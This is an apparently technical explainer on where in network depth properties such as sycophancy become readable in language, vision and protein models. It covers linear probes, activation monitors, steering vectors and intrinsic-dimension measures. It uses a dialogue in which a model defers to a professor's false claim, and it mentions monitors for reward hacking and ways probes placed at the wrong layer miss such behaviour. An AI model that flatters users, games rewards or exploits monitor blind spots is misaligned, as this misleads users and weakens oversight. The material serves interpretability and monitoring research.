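# Where in network depth safety-relevant abstractions appear in language, vision and protein models

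## What does it mean for an abstraction to appear at a certain depth?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as the next word or a label, through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer works on the numbers produced by the layer before it, which are called activations. Researchers have long suspected that properties further removed from the raw input form in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a 2014 study of the image classifier AlexNet that found early layers responded to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019, many studies of networks that process language tested whether a layer's activations reveal grammatical categories or the length of a sentence. Researchers are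 now also interested in properties such as whether a reply is deceptive or flattering, and an engineer who wants to detect or change such a property inside a model has to choose a layer at which to do it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the rest of the computation in a form that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them and adds the result back:

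h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is a token's vector after layer l, h_0 is its starting vector, and block_l is the computation in layer l. Each layer first applies an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and then a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. The formula is simplified, since block_l also depends on the other tokens' vectors, and real blocks also normalise the vectors, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

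Each layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there, so the vector after layer l is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Later layers can therefore recover information that a much earlier layer wrote, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds its analysis on this property. But the stream has limited space. Its width is fixed, at anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, while a single feed-forward step typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear space by writing the negative of what they read. A property can thus become easy to find at one depth and fade at a later one.

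Models have different numbers of layers, so a layer number alone doesn't show how far through a model the layer is. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, puts models on one scale. Layer 24 is 75% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but only 25% of the way through GPT-3, which has 96. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compares models by percentage for this reason. Relative depth is convenient, but it suggests that a model with more layers spreads the same stages over them, which may be false. Some researchers also count layers from zero, which shifts relative depth by about eight percentage points in a 12-layer model.

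### One reply, from word to stance to next word

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) use short dialogues in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In one, a user who claims to be a geography professor says they believe Bishkek is in Germany and asks which country the assistant believes it is in. The candid answer is Kyrgyzstan, while the sycophantic answer, which sacrifices accuracy to defer to the user, is Germany.

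After producing "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", the model must supply the country, which it predicts from the vector of the last token, "in". At depth zero that vector encodes the word "in" and nothing about the rest of the conversation. Attention steps then add information from nearby tokens, so that the vector comes to reflect a phrase about where a city lies. Further layers can add the professor's claim, what the model has learned about Bishkek, and the conflict between the two. If the model represents its stance towards the professor at all, that representation has to form after this information is present. By the last layer the vector must have a form that the output step converts into a high score for "Germany" or for "Kyrgyzstan".

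This sequence is a sketch. The stages may overlap, and finding where each falls in a given model requires measurement. A model could also produce "Germany" by copying it from the user's message, without representing deference internally.

An abstraction is a representation that groups inputs by a property not visible in their surface form and that holds across contexts. Stance is one example. A reply's wording does not show whether it is sycophantic, because honest agreement with a user who is right reads exactly the same. Bajwa and Poesio made such honest agreements 29% of their candid examples, so that a classifier that had learned only to spot agreement would get them wrong. Sycophancy depends on the reply, the user's claim and whether that claim is true. To hold across contexts, the representation should also respond when a mathematics professor gets a multiplication wrong, which Bajwa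 and Poesio also tested.

A safety-relevant concept is a property that an overseer would want to detect or change. Examples are sycophancy, deception, harmfulness, refusal, and high stakes, meaning that the model's actions could have serious consequences. Examples in the *Technical primer* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, include mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies.

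### Present, readable, used

The statement that sycophancy "appears at layer 15" can mean that the activations at that layer contain information about sycophancy, that a simple classifier can extract that information, or that the model uses it.

Requiring only that information be present in a layer's activations sets a very low bar. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard autoregressive transformers (those that predict text one token at a time), two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The network's activations are a real-analytic, and so very smooth, function of its weights. For any two prompts, the vectors therefore coincide either under every setting of the weights or only on a set of settings of measure zero. One can construct weights that keep the two prompts apart,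 which rules out the first possibility. Random initialisation lands in the measure-zero set with probability zero, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at a single layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector.

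Every layer therefore contains the whole prompt and every property that the prompt determines. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar conclusion about BERT, an earlier language model, using information theory in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let S be a sentence, R the model's representation of it and T a property of interest. The mutual information I(T;R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Processing cannot create information, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S), and the two sides are equal if every sentence has its own representation. By this standard, sycophancy and every other property of the text appear at layer 0. Presence varies with depth only for a single token's vector, which contains no information about the other tokens before the first attention step.

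Layers change how easily something outside the network can extract information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw computer code for the same picture. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person in the lion's path. In this sense, a property is readable at a layer only if a simple classifier can extract it from the activations there.

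Pimentel and colleagues dispute that the classifier should be simple. They argue for always using the best-performing classifier, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the representation. That follows if the goal is to measure information. But if a model preserves its input, a perfect classifier of unlimited complexity would score the same at every layer, and a plot of its accuracy against depth would be flat. The layers differ in how easily the information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

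A property may be readable from the activations and still have no effect on the output. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the activations and measure how much the model's main task suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that how well a classifier reads a property does not necessarily track how important the property is for the task. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the Bishkek case, a researcher could take the vectors at some layer from a run where the professor gets the country right and insert them into the run where the professor gets it wrong. If the reply changes, those vectors influenced it.

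The layers where classifiers can read a concept can differ from the layers where that concept affects the model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. They found middle-layer activations that influenced the model's count even though classifiers could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, classifiers could read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer.

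Some philosophers define representation partly by use. Under Harding's 2023 criterion, a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property to perform the task in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every attribution of a representation to one task and makes it less general. For oversight, it is more useful to distinguish the properties that can be read from a model from those the model uses, because different tools depend on them. A detector can work with a property that is only readable, as long as it remains linked to the model's behavior, but an intervention has to act on something the model uses.

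### Probes, monitors and steering vectors

The simple classifier in these studies is usually a linear probe. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher runs the model on many labelled replies, stores the activations at layer l, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h_l + b is high for sycophantic replies and low for candid ones. Training the probe does not change the model, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Each token in a reply has its own activation vector, so the researcher must also decide whether to score only the last token or average over all of them. Training one probe per layer gives a depth profile, the curve of probe performance across the model's layers.

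A common measure of that performance is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.9 means the probe ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold above which a reply counts as sycophantic.

The simplest direction for a probe needs no fitting beyond two averages. Write μ⁺ for the mean activation over examples with the property and μ⁻ for the mean over examples without it. The mean-difference direction is

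v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of a new example is v·h_l. (Other names for it are "difference-of-means" and "mass-mean".) When the examples come in matched pairs, with the same professor and the same false claim but different replies, whatever the two members share cancels in the subtraction.

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people use the model and flags inputs or outputs of concern, so it needs a threshold for when to flag. It takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway and the monitor adds little more than a multiplication. The alternative is often a second language model that processes all of the first one's output. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors that the company built to catch reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means earning a good score by cheating on a task.

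The same direction v can also serve as a steering vector. While the model runs, the operator replaces h_l with h_l + αv at one or more layers, and all later layers work on the altered vector. Setting α = 1 moves the average candid activation to the average sycophantic one, since μ⁻ + (μ⁺ − μ⁻) = μ⁺. An operator who wants less flattery would try a negative α, which moves activations in the opposite direction.

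Probes and steering vectors both depend on the layer. A probe placed too early finds little beyond word identities, because the layers that combine the reply with the claim have not yet run. A probe placed too late may miss the property because preparation of the next token has displaced it. In either case, the low score looks like evidence that nothing was wrong. A steering vector may do nothing if it is added at a layer where the model does not use the property. Increasing α to compensate risks the coherence of the text, which Bajwa and Poesio, like others before them, often saw collapse under strong steering. Detection and steering may also need different layers. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers for each separately, and for two of their three behaviours the choices were far apart.

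Monitors typically rely on an AI agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, which makes reading activations more urgent.

### Kinds of model and ways of training them

Layer-by-layer studies cover three kinds of model. Language models process text token by token. Vision models process images: convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, while vision transformers cut it into patches that serve as tokens. Protein models treat a protein as text whose letters are amino acids, the building blocks that cells link into chains to make proteins.

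The output a model is trained to produce matters as much as its input. An autoregressive model learns to predict the next element of a sequence from those before it, and each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The vectors of the professor's claim, for instance, cannot reflect the reply that follows, so a probe for sycophancy has to use the reply's vectors. A masked model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden elements from the context on both sides. A supervised model learns to predict the label that people have given each example, such as "lion".

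The training objective acts most directly on the last layer. In a supervised classifier, as Alain and Bengio point out, training pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. The class is itself an abstraction, so the objective gives no reason to expect it to fade in the final layers. A language model's last layer has to predict a token, and Skean and colleagues suggest that it can become too specialised in this to work well for other tasks. The objective also varies independently of the kind of data, since some image models are trained autoregressively. A difference between a language model and an image classifier may therefore come from the training objective and depend little on whether the data are words or pictures.

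## How can one tell how abstract a layer is?

Researchers cannot measure abstraction directly, so they compare layers using related measures, such as how well a classifier can read a property from a layer's activations or which inputs have activations that lie close together. These measures can give different results, because a property may be easy to read from a layer even when the distances between activations depend mostly on something else.

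### Probe accuracy

The most familiar method is to compare the accuracy of linear probes on held-out examples across layers. It only works for properties that someone has labeled.

Probe accuracy can also approach its maximum early in training. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained probes to recognise elements of the programming language Python inside OpenCoder-1.5B, a 24-layer model that writes code. The probe for the "for" loop, for example, had to distinguish real loops from the word "for" in a comment, a string, a name or another grammatical role. In an untrained copy of the model with random weights, the median accuracy over 164 such elements was 65%. After the first 1,000 training steps, it was 99.8%. At each of the three trained checkpoints probed, between 145 and 148 of the 164 probes reached at least 99%. AUROC had the same limitation, with a median of 1.000.

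Wilam concludes that these accuracies cannot rank elements, layers or checkpoints. The conclusion about layers is a reasonable inference, since the probes read only one layer. If accuracy reached 99% a third of the way through a model and stayed there, it would show where the property became readable, but picking a "best" layer from the rest would depend mostly on noise. A harder contrast did not help, since probes that had to tell "for" loops from the "for" inside a list comprehension also reached a median accuracy of 99.9%. The probe's margin, the distance of an example from the decision boundary, still varied, with a median of 3.2 in the untrained model and 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three trained checkpoints.

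### Intrinsic dimension

A layer may use thousands of numbers for each token, but the activations that real texts produce lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe that surface locally. In six language models whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 numbers, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22.

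Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the estimator that most of these studies use, called TwoNN. For each data point it needs only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and it takes their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁. The ratio depends on dimension because the volume of a ball of radius r grows as r^d. In a space with many dimensions, a slightly larger radius encloses much more volume, so the second neighbour tends to be barely further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly at this small scale, the probability that the ratio is at most μ is

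F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

and the density of the points cancels out. The average ratio is d/(d − 1), which is 2 in two dimensions and about 1.05 in twenty. Fitting d to N observed ratios by maximum likelihood gives the form in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024):

d = N / Σ ln μ_i

For five points with ratios 1.10, 1.25, 1.05, 1.40 and 1.15, the logarithms are 0.095, 0.223, 0.049, 0.336 and 0.140. These add up to 0.843, so the estimate is 5/0.843, or about 5.9. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased version of the formula, which replaces N with N − 1 and yields about 4.7. With thousands of points, the two versions give almost identical estimates.

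The ratio of 1.40 contributes 40% of the sum in this example, so a few isolated points can lower the estimate substantially. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the largest 10%. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, they estimated 6 dimensions with every point included and 22 with the largest ratios left out.

Noise causes a different error. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added slight random noise. A position on the spiral takes one coordinate, but TwoNN gave 2.99, because at the distance of the nearest neighbours the noise hides the curve. Their remedy, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th, which has the density

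f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant here. A computer searches for the d that best fits the observed ratios, and k = 1 gives TwoNN again. The researcher repeats the estimate at many values of k and chooses a range where it is stable. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) varied k from 1 to 4,096 for every model, checkpoint and layer.

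The shape of the curve is more reliable than its absolute values. The number of points needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with its dimension, and Denti and colleagues advise treating high estimates as lower bounds. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) likewise found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data whose true dimension is known. Such bias seems to leave the shape intact. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), a simple estimate from a tenth of the sentences was far too low but kept the overall profile across the layers of a Llama 3 model. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that TwoNN and a second estimator agree at every layer except layer 0.

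Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension would not show what the dimensions represent. Pure noise has a high intrinsic dimension, and a layer that maps every input to nearly the same point has a low one. Two influential studies associate abstraction with different parts of the curve of intrinsic dimension against depth. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) places it where the dimension has fallen after an early peak, while *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) places it at the peak. Both studies needed labelled data to interpret their curves.

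### Neighbourhood overlap with labels

If a layer represents the family of a protein, proteins of one family should lie close together there. Neighbourhood overlap tests this without training a classifier. For each of N data points, the researcher finds the k nearest neighbours at a layer, counts how many carry the same label as the point, and averages the share:

χ = (1/N) Σ_i (neighbours of i with i's label) / k

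A protein with seven relatives among its ten nearest neighbours contributes 0.7. Valeriani and colleagues used k = 10 for proteins and k = 30 for images, and found much the same trend across layers for other values of k.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the labels. The image data had 300 classes with 300 images each, so randomly chosen neighbours would share a label about 0.3% of the time. With equal numbers of sycophantic and candid replies, they would share a label half the time. An overlap of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence of grouping in the image data but weak evidence in the replies.

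This measure uses the whole distance between two activations, which depends most on the properties that vary most, and unlike a probe it gives no special weight to the direction that separates the classes. Suppose a layer mainly separates the geography dialogues from the mathematics dialogues, but also shifts sycophantic replies slightly in one consistent direction. A probe could use that shift to classify the replies almost perfectly, while the nearest neighbours of a sycophantic geography reply would be other geography replies, whether sycophantic or not. A property can therefore be present in a layer even when overlap is low, but high overlap shows that the property is prominent, which probe accuracy alone does not show.

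The same calculation can compare two layers by counting how many of a point's neighbours are the same in both. Low overlap between consecutive layers indicates that the model is rearranging its data there. This version uses no labels, so it cannot show whether the new arrangement is more abstract.

### Information imbalance

Overlap between two layers is symmetric, and so it cannot show that one layer preserves the distinctions of another while adding its own. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, proposed an asymmetric measure, the information imbalance. For each point i, one finds its nearest neighbour in space A and looks up that neighbour's rank in space B, where rank 1 means nearest, rank 2 second nearest and so on. The imbalance is the average of these ranks, scaled by the number of points:

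Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ r^B_ij, summed over the pairs with r^A_ij = 1

Here r^A_ij is the rank of point j among the neighbours of i in space A. If A predicts B perfectly, the nearest neighbours in A stay near rank 1 in B, and Δ is close to 0. If A is useless for predicting B, their average rank in B is about N/2, and Δ is close to 1. With 1,000 texts, an average rank of 50 gives Δ = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues use this value as their threshold, and say that one layer contains most of the information in another when Δ is below it.

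A map illustrates the asymmetry. Two towns that are close together also have similar longitudes, so position predicts longitude and Δ(position→longitude) is small. But towns with nearly the same longitude may lie at opposite ends of a continent, so Δ(longitude→position) is large. Glielmo and colleagues calculate Δ in both directions to distinguish four cases: the two spaces are equivalent, they are independent, one contains the other, or each has some information that the other lacks.

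Cheng and colleagues calculated the imbalance Δ from each layer of several language models to the first layer. A high Δ shows that texts have different neighbours in the two layers. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the later layer no longer contains the information in the initial representation, which is too strong, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a prompt can almost surely be recovered from any layer. Randomly scrambling the neighbours would also raise Δ. The measure can therefore show that a layer has moved away from the surface form of its input, but finding out what it has moved towards takes labelled data.

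The choice of measure affects the result. Cheng and colleagues also tried three common measures of similarity between layers, including neighbourhood overlap. Only linear CKA gave interpretable results that broadly agreed with the information imbalance.

### Matrix-based entropy

Skean and colleagues describe layers by how evenly their activations spread over different directions. They stack N activation vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and form K = ZZᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of vectors. The eigenvalues λ_i of K give the strength of the activations along each principal direction, and dividing them by their sum, tr(K), turns them into shares. The matrix-based entropy of order α is

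S_α(Z) = [1/(1 − α)] log Σ_i (λ_i / tr(K))^α

They mostly use α = 1, where the formula becomes the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ p_i log p_i. Four equal shares give log 4 = 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. Taking the exponential converts these values into an effective number of directions, 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

For prompt entropy, the rows of Z are the tokens of one text, so a low value means that the model has made those tokens similar to one another. For dataset entropy, each row is the average vector of a whole text, so a low value means that different texts have become similar. A layer could make the tokens within each text similar and still keep the texts distinct.

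Entropy and intrinsic dimension are both described as measures of compression, but they can move in opposite directions. A spiral that winds through many directions has an intrinsic dimension of one but a high entropy, because entropy measures spread along straight directions and does not account for curvature. The entropy formula also does not subtract the mean, so a large component shared by all the vectors dominates the eigenvalues and makes the entropy low, however much the vectors differ otherwise. Noise spread evenly over all directions has the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that a representation is rich.

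### The logit lens

A language model's output step normally acts on the last layer's vector. With the logit lens, the researcher applies it to an earlier layer instead:

scores at layer l = U · norm(h_l)

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The resulting scores rank the whole vocabulary at each depth. The approach is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so if layer 20 has begun to raise a token's score, that token may already score highly there.

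In the Bishkek dialogue, suppose the top-ranked token after "in" were "the" at layer 10, "Kyrgyzstan" at layer 20 and "Germany" at layer 30. That would suggest the model had the correct answer available before it deferred to the user. One could not tell this from the final output alone. The logit lens needs no training or labels.

The lens can only express what a layer contains as a preference for the next token. A layer might represent deference clearly while the lens showed only a list of countries, because deference has no token. Early layers may also encode information in a form that later layers must convert before the output step can use it. The lens then returns nonsense, which is little evidence about what the layer contains. For the same reason, scores that improve with depth show that the vectors are getting closer to an output, which in the final layers of a language model may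 mean they are becoming less abstract.

### Skipping layers and adding directions

Unlike the measures so far, some methods change the model and record the effect on its output. For example, a researcher can skip layer l by setting h_l = h_(l−1), so that the layer adds nothing to the stream, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Skipping every layer after l gives exactly the prediction of the logit lens. Cheng and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which removing late layers, apart from the last, did less damage than removing earlier ones.

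Skipping a layer removes only what that layer would have added to the residual stream and leaves what earlier layers added. The test is therefore much more informative about where the model computes something than about where the result can be read. A small effect may also mean that other layers compensated.

Adding a direction is a more specific test. If adding a sycophancy direction at layer 15 makes "Germany" more likely, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, then later layers respond to that direction. If the direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the direction, the layer or the strength could be wrong. An effect at very high strength is also ambiguous, because it may depend on activations the model never produces by itself.

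### Abstraction as transfer between contexts

An abstraction should hold across contexts, and this can be tested directly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use images of squares and circles in red and blue. They take the mean activation for each of the four classes and find the direction from circle to square twice, once among the red shapes (u_red) and once among the blue ones (u_blue). Their abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

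α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

A score of 1 means the shape direction is the same for both colours, 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. For sycophancy, one could compare the mean-difference direction from geography dialogues with the one from mathematics dialogues.

The score predicts how well a probe transfers. If a probe uses the red shapes' direction and is tested on blue shapes, its error is approximately Φ(−α‖u_blue‖/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue shapes' scores. When ‖u_blue‖/2σ is 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. Within-context accuracy could be 98% in all three cases, so a transfer test can distinguish layers where an ordinary probe is equally accurate.

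Yang and colleagues also derived how the score should change with depth. The class means differ by shape, by colour and by an interaction that separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. The interaction points one way among the red shapes and the opposite way among the blue ones, so it pulls the two shape directions apart. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Training changes both strengths, and in a network of purely linear layers they could solve the equations for this exactly. For a network with L hidden layers, their results combine after training into

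arctanh α_l = [1 − l/(L+1)] arctanh α_x + [l/(L+1)] arctanh α_y

where α_x is the abstraction score of the raw inputs and α_y that of the training targets. On the arctanh scale, which stretches out values close to 1, every layer takes an equal step from the inputs to the targets. One of their simulated tasks has α_x = 0.38 and α_y = 0.75. With eight hidden layers the formula gives 0.57 at layer 4 and 0.72 at layer 8.

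Abstraction therefore grows with depth only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Labels such as "square" and "red" easily meet this condition. Yang and colleagues point out that the targets in next-token prediction are noisier, so it is less clear that they meet it. Under the formula, abstraction either only rises or only falls from inputs to targets, so it cannot peak in the middle of a network, where Skean and colleagues often found the most useful layers of language models. The exact solution also leaves out the nonlinear functions inside real layers. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the theory predicts that common nonlinear functions usually lower the abstraction score and never raise a positive one.

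The tests on image models support the prediction about depth. In small convolutional networks trained on coloured shapes, the score rose from layer to layer, and networks with more layers ended with higher scores. It also rose through the 24 layers of DINOv3, a large vision transformer. For the language model Gemma 4 E2B, Yang and colleagues instead removed the nonlinear function from the final layer and tested 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The mean score rose from 0.21 to 0.24, and probe accuracy on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. This supports the prediction about nonlinear functions, but they measured only the last layer, so the prediction about depth remains untested for language models.

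They also looked at recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V4 and IT, which processes images at a later stage than V4. They used pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals to test two concepts, whether a thing is natural and whether it has limbs. The direction for limbs runs from boat to table in one context and from fruit to animal in the other. Using 88 recording sites in each area, they found scores about 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both concepts. Probes trained in one context and tested in the other were right 60% of the time for limbs and 66% for naturalness in IT, against 37% and 39% in V4. The difference agrees with the theory, but results below 50% mean that the V4 directions tended to point the wrong way in the new context, and the IT results are not far above chance. Four picture categories and two macaques are also a small basis for a claim about cortex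 in general.

### Correlates, pooling and unused information

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may only be correlated with the concept. Wilam generated the code examples by computer and tried to make them differ only in the target, but other differences remained. For the "while" loop, all negative examples contained a comparison such as x < 5, but only 69% of positive ones did. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by detecting comparisons without representing loops. Testing in a new context exposes such a shortcut only if the correlation is absent there. If some other feature accompanies sycophancy in every dialogue the researcher has collected, a probe that detects only that feature would also pass the transfer test.

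The choice of which token vectors to use, and whether to average them, can change how a measure varies across all layers. Valeriani and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues use the last token, the only one in an autoregressive model whose vector can reflect the entire text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why the two studies associate abstraction with different phases of the intrinsic dimension. Averaging can also dilute a signal. If only five tokens in a reply of fifty carry information about stance, the averages for sycophantic and candid replies differ by only a tenth of the distance at those five tokens. A layer could then look uninformative even though a probe on the right tokens would work well.

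A probe can also reach high accuracy on a network that has learned nothing. When Wilam probed the internal neurons of the untrained OpenCoder model, the median accuracy was 80%. A network with random weights does not use the concept of a loop, but its activations still depend on the input in ways that a classifier can exploit. Probe results therefore need an untrained model as a baseline, and showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention. For 16 elements of Python whose grammar fixes the next token, Wilam switched off the 5% of neurons that responded most to each element. In the fully pretrained model, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats (a unit of log-probability) more than switching off the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons therefore contribute to the model's predictions, but they were spread over all 24 layers, so the experiment could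 not show at which depth the model uses them.

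## Where do abstract representations form in language models?

In 2019, several groups trained probes on the layers of BERT and found that grammatical structure became readable in earlier layers than meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick called their paper *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* because older language software also worked out grammar before meaning. But Valeriani and colleagues note that studies of where meaning forms have given contrasting results, possibly because language is complex and the models kept changing. BERT is also a masked model, while most current language models are autoregressive.

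### A peak of intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues studied five autoregressive models with about 7 billion parameters each: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which could end mid-sentence, from each of three text collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile (a mix of web pages, books and code). They took the last token's vector after every layer and used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's set of vectors.

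The dimension was on the order of ten throughout, far below 4,096, but it changed with depth. In four of the models it began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 (20% of the way through) and had mostly fallen by layer 20 (63%). In OPT the peak was later and narrower, from about layer 17 (53%) to layer 23 (72%). These limits depend partly on a convention, since Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the first point after the maximum where the curve changes from bending down to bending up. All five models also had a second peak near the output, which was lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

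Two checks suggest that the first peak comes from what the models have learned about language. First, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in each collection, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. On this text the dimension stayed low at every layer. If the peak only reflected how varied the input was, shuffled text should have produced a peak at least as high. Second, Pythia had no peak before training and developed one as training went on. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

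To find out what the layers in the peak represent, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer on five tasks. Two tasks tested for surface features, which were the sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contained. The syntax task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, as in "They were in present droves". The two meaning tasks were to detect whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility", and whether two clauses were in the wrong order, so that the events no longer made sense. The classifiers were small neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units, so they could find information that a linear probe would miss. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the classifiers were not simply memorising examples.

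Accuracy on sentence length fell sharply from the start of the peak or shortly before it. Accuracy on word content dropped after the first few layers and rose again after the peak. Accuracy on syntax and meaning generally rose to its highest level during the peak, then stayed almost constant up to the last layer. These changes follow the position of the peak rather than a fixed layer number, as OPT shows most clearly. Its peak comes late, and so do its drop in accuracy on sentence length and its best scores on syntax and meaning.

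Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in two tasks closer to what an overseer might want. They trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic comments and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the peak and remained high in later layers. Toxicity is a property of the text the model reads, so this result does not show where a model represents its own deception or sycophancy.

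The experiment provides little evidence about whether syntax still appears in earlier layers than meaning. Accuracy on both peaked within the same broad range of layers, and only one task tested syntax. Cheng and colleagues left out three other grammatical tasks because accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, and two more because the results were hard to interpret.

The peak layers also stood out on information imbalance. Texts that were nearest neighbours in these layers tended to be far apart in the first layer. Neighbours in the peak layers were poor predictors of neighbours in later layers, so the model keeps rearranging its representations after the peak. However, the neighbours in the peak layers were similar across models.

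An early peak may help a model predict the next token. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, predictions tended to be better when the peak started earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes analysing its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction. But the 15 points come from only five models, and OPT, whose peak is much later, may account for much of the correlation.

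### Peak or valley?

A year earlier, Valeriani and colleagues had placed abstraction in the layers after the peak, where dimensionality reaches a minimum. They proposed finding the most meaningful layers without labels by looking for this minimum. Cheng and colleagues rejected this for language.

The two studies differed in almost every choice they made:

| | Valeriani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
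|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Protein and image models | Language models |
| Evidence on text | Llama-2-70B, one sentiment dataset | Five models, three text collections, seven tasks |
| Vector for each text | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Texts used to estimate dimension | The sentiment sentences | General text |
| Estimator | TwoNN | GRIDE |
| Test for meaning | Share of nearest neighbours with the same label | Trained classifiers |
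| Where meaning appears | First minimum after the peak, at about 30% depth | During the peak, mostly between 20% and 63% depth |

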